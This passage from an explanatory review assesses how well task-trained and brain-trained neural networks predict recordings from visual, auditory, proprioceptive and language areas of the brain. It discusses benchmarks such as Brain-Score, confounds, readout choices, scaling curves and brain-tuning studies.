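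This matters because properties of natural pictures tend to occur together. In ordinary photographs, cats have both the shape and the texture of cats, so a network's texture features could predict the responses of neurons that actually respond to shape. When a picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture, people call it a cat, while networks often classify it by texture. Bowers and colleagues want "severe" tests, which a model would very probably fail if it were wrong in some relevant way. In the table's terms, few of the other good networks would pass a severe test.

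In *Let's move forward* (2023), DiCarlo and colleagues object that the critics offer no better model and defend public benchmarks as the way to compare models. They also describe plans to extend Brain-Score, including a controlled experiment on how people and networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (2023), Golan, Taylor and colleagues reply that networks can express many hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not refute the approach. They want models that account for both natural pictures and controlled experiments. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2023), Doerig, Sommers and colleagues describe this approach in more detail.

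Two other commentators, Love and Mok, see little point in falsifying models that everyone knows are incomplete. They would instead ask which model is most probable given the data. Bowers and colleagues answer that this depends on which data researchers include. If researchers included the main findings of psychology, the most probable model would often be one that cannot process photographs. One such model, JIM, recognises simple line drawings and accounts for people's sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together. Bowers and colleagues also deny that they want to abandon deep networks, and complain that DiCarlo and colleagues never address confounds.

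Bowers and colleagues have the better argument about what an unfitted match can show. The best available model may still score well because of a confound, so the lack of a better model does not answer their objection. Comparing many networks, as Golan and colleagues propose, helps most when the networks differ in one respect at a time, but Bowers and colleagues note that they usually differ in several, such as architecture, learning rule and objective. Still, the possibility of a confound does not show that one produced any particular score. For most published scores, nobody knows how many networks with quite different representations would have done as well.

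### How brain data can still get in

Brain recordings can influence a network even when they don't enter the loss. For example, Kubilius and colleagues trained the weights of their network, CORnet-S, only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But they openly describe using brain data in several decisions around that training.

| Where brain data can enter | What researchers do | In CORnet-S |
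|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Keep the design that best predicts the brain | Four blocks modelled on V1, V2, V4 and IT, chosen after tests of hundreds of architectures |
| Properties of V1 | Build known features of V1 neurons into the first layers | A simple first block assigned to V1, with no detailed model of its neurons |
| Choice of layer | Compare the layer that best predicts each area | Blocks assigned to areas in advance, but the best time point chosen by score |
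| Readout | Fit weights to the recordings | A separate fit for each recording site |
| Selection by benchmark | Keep the network with the highest score | The stage of training with the highest Brain-Score |

The architecture is recurrent, meaning a block's output goes back through the same block. Signals pass through the V2 and IT blocks twice and through the V4 block four times, because this was the smallest configuration that achieved the best scores. The team also used Brain-Score to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on ImageNet test photographs reached 74.4%, but they kept a version from a few rounds of training earlier, with 73.1% accuracy, because its Brain-Score was higher.

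Other networks use more brain data in their design. Tuckute and colleagues describe work in which researchers matched a network's first stage to measured properties of V1. This made the network more robust to altered images and improved its predictions of higher visual areas. It may be a good way to build a model, but the resemblance to V1 comes from the design, so it isn't evidence that task training produces V1-like representations.

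Using brain recordings to choose between networks usually passes on much less information from the recordings than training on them does. If researchers fix a list of 512 architectures and use recordings only to pick one, the choice carries at most nine bits of information, because 2⁹ = 512. Training on recordings can adjust millions of weights. In practice, researchers base new designs on the ones that scored well, so the recordings can have more influence than the number of tested networks suggests.

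Public leaderboards extend this search to the whole field. Schrimpf (2020) and co-authors recommend that researchers continually build models, test them against all available data, drop the less accurate ones and improve the rest. Researchers had submitted over 200 networks to Brain-Score by the time Bowers and colleagues wrote. Selecting networks by benchmark score may favour those that suit the benchmark's particular datasets. One network scored 0.783 on one V1 dataset, ranking in the top ten, but 0.245 on another, where it ranked outside the top 110.

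Researchers can check for this by testing the final network on recordings they didn't use for any earlier choice. Kubilius and colleagues found that networks with higher IT scores also tended to do better on recordings from new monkeys (a correlation of 0.87) and on recordings made with very different photographs (0.57). These results support using the benchmark to rank networks. But the comparisons left out CORnet-S, so they don't show that it would keep its lead on new data.

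Part of that lead also came from the choice of tests. On the test of response timing in IT, CORnet-S scored 0.25, while networks without recurrence automatically scored zero. The overall Brain-Score averages four tests, so this one contributed about 0.06 of CORnet-S's 0.471. Without this test, CORnet-S was still one of the top models.

CORnet-S shows that an architecture exists in which training on object labels produces good predictions of IT. It does not show that the same training would work as well in an architecture chosen without brain data. That is one of four rival explanations that researchers need to test before they credit the task with a high score:

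- The architecture may produce most of the score, with little contribution from training.
- The stimuli or recordings may contain a confound, such as texture that varies together with shape.
- The readout may be so permissive that it can predict the brain from many different sets of features.
- The task may have many solutions, in which case a network could perform it well without sharing the brain's representation, and the score might reflect only what the solutions have in common. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that harder tasks leave fewer solutions.

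## How well do task-trained networks predict brain responses?

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that a network predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, the first score these explanations had to account for. They also compared thousands of networks, which gave further evidence for the role of the task.

### Thousands of candidate networks

Yamins and colleagues first tested whether networks that recognise objects better also predict IT responses better. Their convolutional networks varied in 57 settings, such as the number of layers (only one to three) and the threshold at which a unit responds. The weights were random numbers whose range depended on some of these settings, whereas most later networks learned their weights from labelled photographs. To optimise a network, the researchers searched for better settings.

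They chose the candidates in three ways:

- 2,016 networks had random settings.
- 2,043 came from a search for settings that gave high accuracy at sorting pictures into eight categories.
- 1,876 came from a search for settings that gave good predictions of IT.

For each network, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify a picture's category from the top layer, and how well a linear readout from that layer predicted responses at the 168 IT sites. Accuracy and IT prediction correlated at 0.55 among the random networks and at 0.78 among those optimised for accuracy. Accuracy therefore accounted for 30% (0.55²) and 61% (0.78²) of the variation in IT prediction, respectively. No single network setting correlated nearly as strongly with IT prediction, so a simple property such as the size of the image region each unit covers could not explain the link.

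The best networks selected for object recognition accuracy predicted IT responses as well as the best networks selected for predicting IT, although the search for accuracy never used the recordings. Networks selected for predicting IT recognised objects less accurately than those selected for accuracy. This is better evidence for the task hypothesis than one high score, because the two searches used the same family of networks and differed only in the selection criterion. But accuracy and IT prediction were measured on the same pictures, and shallow networks like these tend to struggle when objects vary widely in position, size and angle.

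### The final network and its controls

Yamins and colleagues then searched a larger family of networks, which combined several deeper networks, for accuracy on a separate set of pictures. This search produced the four-layer network of the running example. A classifier trained on its top layer recognised objects as accurately as one trained on the IT recordings, even when the objects' orientation varied by up to 180 degrees and their size by a factor of 2.5. A classifier trained on 128 recording sites in V4 was as accurate only when the objects varied little.

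The network scored 48.5% in IT, nearly twice the score of the best comparison model. The comparison models included raw pixels, models of V1 and V2, and HMAX, an older layered model of the ventral stream. Each layer of the network predicted IT better than the one before.

V4 is a stronger test in one respect, because object recognition directly constrains only a network's output, so the layers in between could have developed in many ways. The second-to-last layer still predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4, more than either the top or the bottom layer. The V2 model, the best of the comparison models, reached 34.1%.

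Many IT neurons respond more to some categories than to others, so any model that separates the categories well might predict their responses. To test this possibility, Yamins and colleagues also fitted a readout from an "ideal observer", a hypothetical model whose only information is the category of each picture. It predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did, and it explained almost none of the variance in V4. Category labels alone therefore cannot produce the network's score, but the control does not rule out other confounds, such as texture.

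About half of the explainable variance in IT remained unexplained. Yamins and colleagues suspected that much of it does not matter for recognition, because the predicted responses reproduced the pattern of similarities across the IT population almost as well as the noise allowed. The match held even for categories they had left out when fitting the readout.

### An early test without a fitted readout

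*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used RSA to compare 37 model representations with IT. The IT data were fMRI recordings from people and single-cell recordings from two monkeys, all of whom had seen the same 92 pictures of isolated objects. The models ranged from hand-designed computer vision features to the layers of a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

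In both species, IT separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces, even when the faces look quite different. None of the hand-designed or lightly trained models reproduced this structure. The deep network came closest, and its last layers approached the noise ceiling for human IT without reaching it.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then used 884 other pictures to train three linear classifiers on the deep network's last layer. The classifiers separated animate from inanimate things, faces from other objects, and bodies from other objects. Their outputs reached the noise ceiling. Combining these outputs with the network's layers, using weights fitted to human IT, improved the match further.

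These results support those of Yamins and colleagues, and come from a different network, different recordings and a measure that needs no fitted readout. They also show how much fitting can help. The unaltered network had most of the information needed to reproduce IT's geometry, but it gave too little weight to the main categories. A linear readout would have hidden this problem by correcting that weighting.

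The title's conclusion, that only supervised models may explain IT, was less secure because the deep network differed from the unsupervised models in depth and amount of training data as well as in its use of labels. Later work with deep self-supervised networks has not supported the conclusion.

### When better recognition stopped helping

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict IT responses less well. They compared 104 networks on three IT datasets from the Brain-Score website. If better recognition made a network more like IT, the far more accurate networks built since 2014 should have predicted IT much better.

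They then tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in regions of IT that respond strongly to faces. Each of two monkeys had seen only 14 photographs, but in many positions relative to its gaze (up to 256 for the first monkey and 49 for the second). The recordings therefore show which parts of each photograph made a neuron respond. The trade-off appeared again, including among self-supervised networks and networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to images.

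In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained over 600 networks, varying the architecture, the number of weights and the number of photographs. Some networks were trained on only one photograph per category, and others on all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. They then compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and with the mistakes primates make when recognising objects.

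They summarised the results with two curves, where *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

The curves give the following approximate values.

| Operations used in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
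| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Limit of the curve | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Each tenfold increase in computation closes about 31% of the remaining gap between the neural score and its limit, but that limit is less than half of the maximum possible score. The behavioural score approaches its limit more slowly and is much further from it. Both limits are extrapolations, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

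The limit of 0.48 is a noise-corrected correlation that combines several visual areas, so it is not comparable with the 48.5% of explainable variance in IT that Yamins and colleagues reported.

Linsley and colleagues found a decline and Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau. Their studies differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Linsley and colleagues | Gokce and Schrimpf |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 135 existing networks that differ in architecture, data and training method | Over 600 networks trained for the study, with the amount of data varied systematically |
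| Recordings | IT neurons in face-selective regions | Neurons in V1 and V2, recording sites in V4 and IT |
| Pictures | 14 photographs per monkey, in many positions | 315 textures for V1 and V2; 2,560 rendered scenes for V4 and IT |
| Readout | Partial least squares | Linear regression |
| Score | Rank correlation, noise-corrected, from the best layer | Ordinary correlation, noise-corrected, from one layer per area |
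| Main comparison | Prediction against ImageNet accuracy | Prediction against size, data and computation |

The choice of networks probably explains much of the difference. Gokce and Schrimpf included many weak networks, so their curves start with a rise. Linsley and colleagues mostly tested fully trained networks, so they saw only the part of the curve after that rise. Both groups found that, among strong networks, better recognition no longer brings better prediction of brain responses.

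It is less clear that prediction gets worse. In one example from Linsley and colleagues, networks with 74.3% and 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted IT equally well, which fits a plateau as well as a decline. The decline also appeared in the Brain-Score data, which include IT recordings that Gokce and Schrimpf used, so the face-selective recordings are not its only source. But more accurate networks also tend to be larger and trained on more data, so comparing existing networks cannot isolate the effect of accuracy.

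Gokce and Schrimpf found that self-supervised networks, which train without labels, levelled off at about the same score as supervised ones. Adding data raised scores more than adding weights did, and they estimate that most of any extra computation should go to data. Scaling up also improved predictions of IT more than those of V1 or V2.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that ImageNet training teaches networks to use the wrong parts of pictures. The IT neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to context associated with faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background. To test this, they trained six networks with an additional loss that grew when the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer differed from the parts people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT better than all the others in all three sets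 of recordings, and explained 50–60% of the variance.

That training used data on human behaviour but no brain recordings. Its success suggests that how a network recognises objects matters more for predicting IT than a few extra points of accuracy. The correlation that Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 held among networks that were much worse at recognition than today's. Recognition accuracy was useful for rejecting poor models of IT, but a high score is not a good reason to accept a network as a model.

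### Hearing

Researchers have also used this design outside vision, most often for language, where confounds in the stimuli are a particular concern. Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) applied it to hearing in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*. They trained a network to recognise 587 spoken words and 41 musical genres against background noise, choosing its architecture from nearly 200 candidates by task performance alone. They then compared the network with fMRI recordings of eight people who had listened to 165 everyday sounds, 113 of which were neither speech nor music.

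The task-trained network explained 69.9% of the variance in a typical voxel of auditory cortex, after correction for noise. A standard model of auditory cortex, which applies fixed filters for changes in pitch and loudness, explained 55.1%. The trained network's advantage over the standard model was about 15 percentage points, which is much less impressive than 69.9%. An untrained network with the same architecture did worse than the standard model.

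The network's intermediate layers best predicted responses in primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first reach the cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. This pattern remained when Kell and colleagues removed all speech and music from the analysis, so it was not due only to some areas preferring the kinds of sound the network had learned. Across 798 combinations of architecture and amount of training, networks that did better on the training tasks also tended to predict brain responses better.

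These results came from one network, so it was unclear how general they were. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested nine networks that other groups had built for purposes such as transcribing speech and separating voices, and ten that they trained. They used the brain recordings from Kell and colleagues' study and a second set from 20 other people who heard the same sounds.

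All ten networks trained for the study outperformed the standard model, but only about half of the others did, and some did much worse. Training on a large dataset to do something useful with sound therefore does not guarantee better predictions than the standard model's. Networks that had learned to recognise speech in noise predicted brain responses better than those that had learned from clean speech. The auditory system constantly has to deal with noise, so this result fits the idea that the right task matters. Networks trained on several tasks at once did best overall.

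Tuckute and colleagues also applied RSA. The networks ranked in a similar order on both measures, but even the good ones scored far below the noise ceiling on RSA and only slightly above the standard model. The advantage of task-trained networks in hearing looks larger when researchers fit a readout than when they use RSA.

### Body sense

Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. In *Task-driven neural network models predict neural dynamics of proprioception* (2024), Marin Vargas, Bisi and colleagues used task-trained networks to investigate what the proprioceptive system is for. It is difficult to record from enough of the muscle sensors that supply this system, so they simulated the sensors' signals with a three-dimensional model of an arm. They trained thousands of networks on these signals, using tasks that represented 16 hypotheses from earlier research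 about the system's purpose. The tasks included estimating the limb's position, recognising actions and encoding the signals efficiently.

The researchers compared the networks with recordings from monkeys making small reaching movements. The recordings came from the cuneate nucleus, an early relay for signals from the arm, and from somatosensory cortex, which receives the signals later. Networks that had learned to estimate the position and velocity of the limb gave the best predictions in both areas. Here too, networks that were better at their task tended to predict neural activity better. The task-trained networks also predicted neural activity better than networks trained directly on the recordings.

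This design can support a claim about function better than a single high score can, because the 16 hypotheses compete on the same recordings and the networks had to generalize from simulated signals to real neurons. But *Artificial intelligence meets body sense* (van Dyck, Bremmer and Dobs, 2024) points out that task-trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the monkeys moved their own arms, but not during passive movements. It also notes that deep layers best predicted both brain areas, although one area comes well before the other in the pathway. The order of layers therefore did not match the order of brain areas, as researchers had found it did in vision and hearing.

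### Playing video games

Two studies from 2026 applied this design to learning and decision-making instead of perception. Both used fMRI recordings of people learning unfamiliar video games whose rules they had to work out. *Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The models received text descriptions of each moment of a person's game. For comparison, the researchers trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward, on the games themselves.

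For the strongest reasoning models, predicted and recorded activity correlated at about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual cortex. The best reinforcement-learning agent stayed below 0.015. These are raw correlations, and even 0.10 corresponds to only 1% of the variance in the recordings. Csaba and colleagues could not easily estimate a noise ceiling because no two games were the same, so the share of explainable variance the models predicted is unknown. The trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times higher than versions with random weights, so their architecture alone is unlikely to have produced the result.

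In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) instead gave models frames from the games. They tested models that process images and text, including some tuned to operate computer interfaces, and averaged the scores over the whole cortex.

| Model | Correlation with recordings |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model, frames and instructions | 0.047 |
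| Action model, frames and instructions | 0.045 |
| Vision-language model, frames only | 0.029 |
| Action model, frames only | 0.027 |
| EMPA, a model that infers the rules of the game | 0.013 |
| DDQN, a reinforcement-learning agent | 0.005 |

The comparison with DDQN is weaker than it looks because Oota and colleagues represented this agent by how often it chose each action, not by its layer activity. They represented EMPA by only eight quantities, but the larger models still scored higher, at about 0.02, when reduced to eight dimensions. Instructions considerably raised the scores of the same frozen networks, so for models like these an alignment score depends on both the network and the prompt.

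In both studies, the agents trained on the games predicted brain responses much worse than general models that had never trained on those games. This does not fit a simple version of the task hypothesis, in which learning a task produces the representations that people use for it. General models have knowledge from enormous training sets, as human players have knowledge from the rest of their lives, and Csaba and colleagues suggest that this knowledge explains the models' advantage.

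We can learn little from the scores about how people or models plan, because Csaba and colleagues recorded each model's activity before it had produced any reasoning. Giving a model more hints about the game, or cutting the history it saw to a tenth, barely changed its score, so the score reflected how the model represented the current state of the game. Skill at playing did not predict the score either. DeepSeek V4-Pro played most like people, but a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, predicted brain activity best.

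## What changes when a network is trained on brain data?

Researchers can also train a network's internal weights on brain recordings. This sometimes improves predictions of brain responses, though often by less than one might expect. Good predictions from such a network are weaker evidence that task training alone produces brain-like representations.

### Three ways to use recordings

A network has internal weights θ and readout weights *w*. The predicted brain response to a picture, *ŷ*, depends on both, and *y* is the recorded response. The designs differ in which weights are fitted to the recordings.

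| Design | What training minimises | Weights the recordings can change | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + α Σ*w*², with θ already fixed by the task | *w* | Did task training produce features that predict the responses linearly? |
| From scratch | Σ ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*), with θ starting at random values | θ and *w* | Can this architecture reproduce the responses, and which parts of it does good prediction need? |
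| Hybrid | λ₁*L*(task) + λ₂*L*(neural) | θ, and *w* either beforehand or at the same time | Do the recordings contain useful information that task training missed? |

In the second row, ℓ is any measure of prediction error. Squared error is common for fMRI. For spike counts, researchers often use the Poisson loss, *ŷ* − *y* log *ŷ*, which is smallest when the prediction *ŷ* equals the recorded count *y*. This loss penalizes the same error less at higher counts, which suits neurons because their responses usually vary more when they fire more. For example, predicting two spikes too many raises the loss by 0.90 when the neuron fires once, but by only 0.18 when it fires 10 times.

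In the hybrid design, *L*(task) is the network's error on its task, *L*(neural) is its error in predicting the recordings, and the two λ's weight these errors. Gokce and colleagues fit the readout first and then freeze it, so only changes inside the network can reduce the neural error. They also average the squared error within each brain area so that areas with many voxels don't dominate.

Training from scratch needs a lot of recordings. Researchers therefore usually train one network for all the neurons or voxels, with a separate readout for each, so that every neuron's responses help set the shared weights.

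### Networks trained only on recordings

In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) compared the first two designs on the same 166 V1 neurons, recorded while two monkeys looked at photographs and at textures generated from them. One model was a readout from VGG-19, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Another was a three-layer convolutional network trained from scratch on the recordings. They also fitted two older kinds of V1 model.

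| Model | Numbers fitted to the recordings | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen VGG-19, fifth of 16 layers | 4,250,278 | 51.6% |
| Three-layer network trained from scratch | 167,858 | 49.8% |
| Bank of fixed edge filters | 920,470 | 45.6% |
| One linear filter per neuron, then a nonlinearity | 265,766 | 16.3% |

The task-trained network, VGG-19, scored slightly higher than the brain-trained one, although it wasn't trained to imitate V1. But the VGG-19 model had about 25 times as many parameters fitted to the recordings, nearly all of them in the readout. A penalty that pushed most of these readout weights towards zero prevented overfitting. Without any penalties on the readout, the model's score fell to 33%.

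With a fifth of the recordings, the VGG-19 model predicted about as well as it did with all of them, while the network trained from scratch did much worse. Cadena and colleagues conclude that more recordings would probably not help the VGG-19 model, because its remaining error comes from a mismatch between its features and V1. The network trained from scratch might well improve with more recordings, so its score of 49.8% may not be the most that training on recordings can achieve.

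Larger datasets have since made from-scratch training more competitive. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks on fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 scenes. Their main network predicted about 80% of voxels in V1 to V4 better than AlexNet did. It also did better on artificial pictures, such as gratings and noise, that were not in its training data. AlexNet is an early object-recognition network, so the study leaves open how brain-trained networks compare with the best task-trained ones. The brain-trained networks explained only 37% to 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and area.

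St-Yves and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether good prediction requires a hierarchy. In task-trained networks, early layers tend to predict early visual areas best, and deeper layers tend to predict later areas best. One explanation is that a model of V4 has to compute something like V1's representation first. To test this, they trained one network on all four visual areas together and another with a separate branch for each area. The readouts could use every layer in both networks, so either network could have learned a hierarchy.

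The two networks predicted the recordings about equally well, though in V4 the separate branch did better for 68% of voxels. In both networks, the readouts covered larger parts of the picture for later areas, as receptive fields in the brain do, but only the shared network used more processing steps for later areas. The separate branches had more weights in total, which might have made up for a worse design. But when St-Yves and colleagues matched the networks' sizes, neither design had a clear advantage.

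This result shows that a network can accurately predict responses in V1 to V4 without processing information hierarchically, so accurate prediction alone cannot establish that the visual system is hierarchical. Anatomy and experiments that switch off V1 provide separate evidence that it is. Training from scratch suits this kind of question because researchers can remove a feature of the architecture and train the rest of the network on the recordings.

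### Selectivity without labels

*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* applies the same design to four higher areas, which respond most to faces, bodies, written words and places. For each area, the researchers trained a network on fMRI recordings from four people. The networks reached about 65% of the noise ceiling, roughly the same as a network of similar depth trained on ImageNet.

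They then froze the networks and fitted new readouts for four other people. After only 100 pictures, the networks for faces, bodies and places had reached more than 78% of their final scores, compared with 60% to 67% for the ImageNet network. The brain-trained networks may have had an advantage because they contained mostly features that these areas use, so the readouts had fewer irrelevant features to filter out.

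The networks received no category labels, but units in the network trained on face-area data became detectors for heads, and units in the network trained on word-area data responded to signboards. These results confirm that the areas are selective but don't explain why.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers removed all pictures containing an area's preferred category and trained new networks on the rest. Most of the selectivity remained. For example, a network trained on the face area's responses to pictures without faces still responded strongly to faces. This suggests that the area detects visual patterns that are typical of faces but also occur elsewhere, rather than using machinery that works only on faces.

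### A shared model for many mice

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model on mouse visual cortex. A "foundation model" is trained on a large dataset and then adapted to many uses. This model's shared core learned from the activity of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, which watched more than 900 minutes of video in total. The model also takes the animal's eye position, running and pupil size as input, because activity in visual cortex depends on behaviour as well as on the video.

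Wang and colleagues then froze the core and adapted the rest of the model to four new mice. The adapted models needed less than 30 minutes of video from each mouse to reach a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65, while models trained separately on each mouse needed over an hour.

The advantage also held for stimuli unlike the training videos, such as moving dots, flashing spots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the adapted models reached a correlation of 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video, while the separate models again needed more than an hour of video to do so. The model also helped classify neurons into anatomical types, although its training used no anatomical data.

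These tests are demanding because both the animals and the kinds of stimuli were new, so they are good evidence that the core captures regularities shared across mice. The model is also useful for trying out experiments on a computer before running them on animals.

### Adding brain data to task training

Gokce and colleagues tested whether recordings can improve a network that has already learned a task. They also measured the effects of more task training and of more data for the readout, so all three effects can be compared.

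More task training raised scores on all eight datasets, from electrode recordings to EEG, but with diminishing returns. This extends to human brain data the plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf had found in macaque recordings. Gokce and colleagues fitted curves to over 600 networks, and 12 others, some trained on more than two billion images, followed the same curves.

Architecture mattered most when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the ventral stream, did well after very little training. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how to combine information across them, did poorly at first but could surpass CORnet-S with more training. Different architectures ended up with similar scores.

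Among networks with at least 40% recognition accuracy, accuracy and alignment remained correlated, at 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet. This counts against the view that better recognition now makes networks worse models of the brain. But 40% is a low threshold by current standards, so we can infer little about the best networks from these correlations.

Gokce and colleagues then fine-tuned several networks with the hybrid loss, alternating between batches of ImageNet photographs and batches of brain recordings. They used six of the datasets, one at a time, and tested each resulting network on all eight. The small vision transformer they studied most closely, ViT-S, improved from 0.529 to 0.535 on average, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The larger ViT-L improved from 0.539 to 0.547. Convolutional networks gained little or nothing.

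These gains are small, but several checks suggest that they are real:

- The scores rose as the number of recordings used for fine-tuning increased. The exception was one noisy EEG dataset, where fine-tuning slightly lowered the average score.
- Shuffling the recordings, so that each picture went with the response to another picture, substantially reduced alignment.
- Fine-tuning on one dataset usually helped on others. For ViT-S, the average gain was 0.011 on the dataset used for fine-tuning, 0.006 on others of the same type and 0.005 on other types of recording.

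A network trained on fMRI data could get better at predicting that data by learning the quirks of a particular scanner. A gain that carries over to EEG is harder to explain this way. The recordings apparently contain information about vision that ImageNet training misses, although there may not be enough data yet to extract much of it.

The gain is also small partly because Gokce and colleagues changed the network gently. They tried training for longer and with larger steps, but the most aggressive setting lowered the score on the fine-tuning dataset itself by 0.16. Brain datasets are small compared with image collections, so strong fine-tuning can destroy useful features faster than it adds new ones.

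### The score also depends on the readout's data

The largest gains came from fitting the readout on more pictures, without changing the network at all. Gokce and colleagues describe the relationship with the curve

*S*(*F*) = *E* − *A F*^(−α)

where *S* is the alignment score, *F* is the number of pictures used to fit the readout, *E* is the score that the curve approaches, and *A* and α describe how large the initial gap is and how fast it closes. (This α is not the ridge penalty.) For four of the six datasets in this analysis, the fitted limit *E* was 1.0, the noise ceiling. It was above 0.9 for the large macaque dataset and about 0.8 for the Natural Scenes Dataset.

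A perfect score may be unattainable in practice even when the limit is 1.0. For the noisiest EEG dataset, α is about 0.05, so halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many pictures. Nobody can check the curve that far out, but the rise within the measured range is enough to change how one should interpret a score.

Fitting the readout on more pictures raises the score even when the network is unchanged, so a score of 0.53 does not mean that a network has 53% of the brain's representation. The remaining 0.47 may include both information that the network lacks and information that it has but the readout would need more pictures to extract.

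The type of readout matters too. Gokce and colleagues compared several on the same six datasets.

| Readout | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-rank linear, after averaging over positions in the picture | 0.428 |
| Small neural network, after the same averaging | 0.440 |
| Ordinary linear | 0.516 |
| Attention, with part of the readout shared between people | 0.527 |

The attention readout learns which parts of the picture to use, and it has about a tenth as many parameters as the linear readout. Switching from the linear readout to the attention readout raised the average score by 0.011, nearly twice the gain from fine-tuning ViT-S on brain data. For comparison, the lowest and highest scores in the table differ by 0.099. Nonlinearity alone did not improve the score. The small neural network did worse than the linear readout, probably because the averaging discards where in the picture each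 feature occurred.

Reporting the score for several sizes of fitting set helps show what limits it. If the curve is flat, as it was for VGG-19 in the V1 study by Cadena and colleagues, the shortfall probably comes from the network's features or the type of readout. If the curve is still rising, the score is limited partly by the number of recordings. Comparing networks at a single size gives them all the same data, but the result can change at another size. In the study of face, body, word and place areas, the brain-trained networks' advantage in new people was largest when the readouts were fitted to few pictures.

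### Raising and lowering a language model's brain match

If brain-like representations help a network do its task, removing them should make it worse at the task. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested this with three small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about a billion weights. The fMRI recordings came from people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book or a set of autobiographical stories.

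They fine-tuned each model in three ways, always with a hybrid loss that combined a language term and a brain term:

- For the "brain-misaligned" version, training improved the brain readout while pushing the model's internal weights in the direction that made the readout's predictions worse. This technique is called gradient reversal. It removes features that help to predict the recordings.
- The "brain-preserving" version went through the same procedure with the recordings in shuffled order. Any damage from the procedure itself should affect both versions.
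- For the "brain-tuned" version, training changed the internal weights to make the predictions better.

Merlin and Toneva compared the first two versions only where they predicted words about equally well but differed significantly in how well they predicted the brain. For BERT and the Harry Potter recordings, six of the eight participants met these conditions. Merlin and Toneva then trained simple classifiers on the models' representations for more than 200 datasets that test knowledge of grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and discourse.

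The brain-preserving models did significantly better overall than the misaligned ones. They also did better on average in each of the five areas of language, but none of these five differences was significant when averaged over all models and recordings. The results for GPT-2 were weak. With the Harry Potter recordings, the overall difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055). With the other stories, gradient reversal had less effect on the brain match, and the results were inconsistent.

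Merlin and Toneva take this as evidence that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Features that predict the brain's response to a story probably include word meanings and sentence structure, and a model that loses those features will do worse on tests of meaning and grammar whether or not they resemble anything in the brain. The shuffled recordings don't control for this, because removing the features that predict them removes little linguistic information. A stricter control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information, chosen without brain data.

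The brain-tuned models outperformed the brain-preserving ones in every setting, but the difference may not come from the order of the recordings alone, because only the brain-preserving models had undergone gradient reversal. The brain-tuned models also did better than the original models in most settings, but worse in some.

Brain-tuning has had clearer effects on speech models, which learn from raw audio. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) fine-tuned two such models, Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They trained a separate model for each participant and kept two of the 27 stories for testing. The fine-tuning started from task-trained weights and used brain data alone, with no task term in the loss.

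In the original models, the upper-middle layers best predicted the brain's late language regions, which process meaning. After brain-tuning, the last layers predicted these regions best. The last layers also became better at identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and at telling apart three types of sentence in a speech collection. Predictions of primary auditory cortex and recognition of single words changed little.

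Moussa and Toneva argue that this order, from sound in the early layers to more complex information in the late ones, makes the tuned models better stand-ins for human speech processing. That may be true, but tuning on brain recordings partly produced the order. The original models are the relevant test of whether learning from speech alone produces the brain's processing stages, and their last layers did not follow this order.

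### Looking for task information in brain-trained networks

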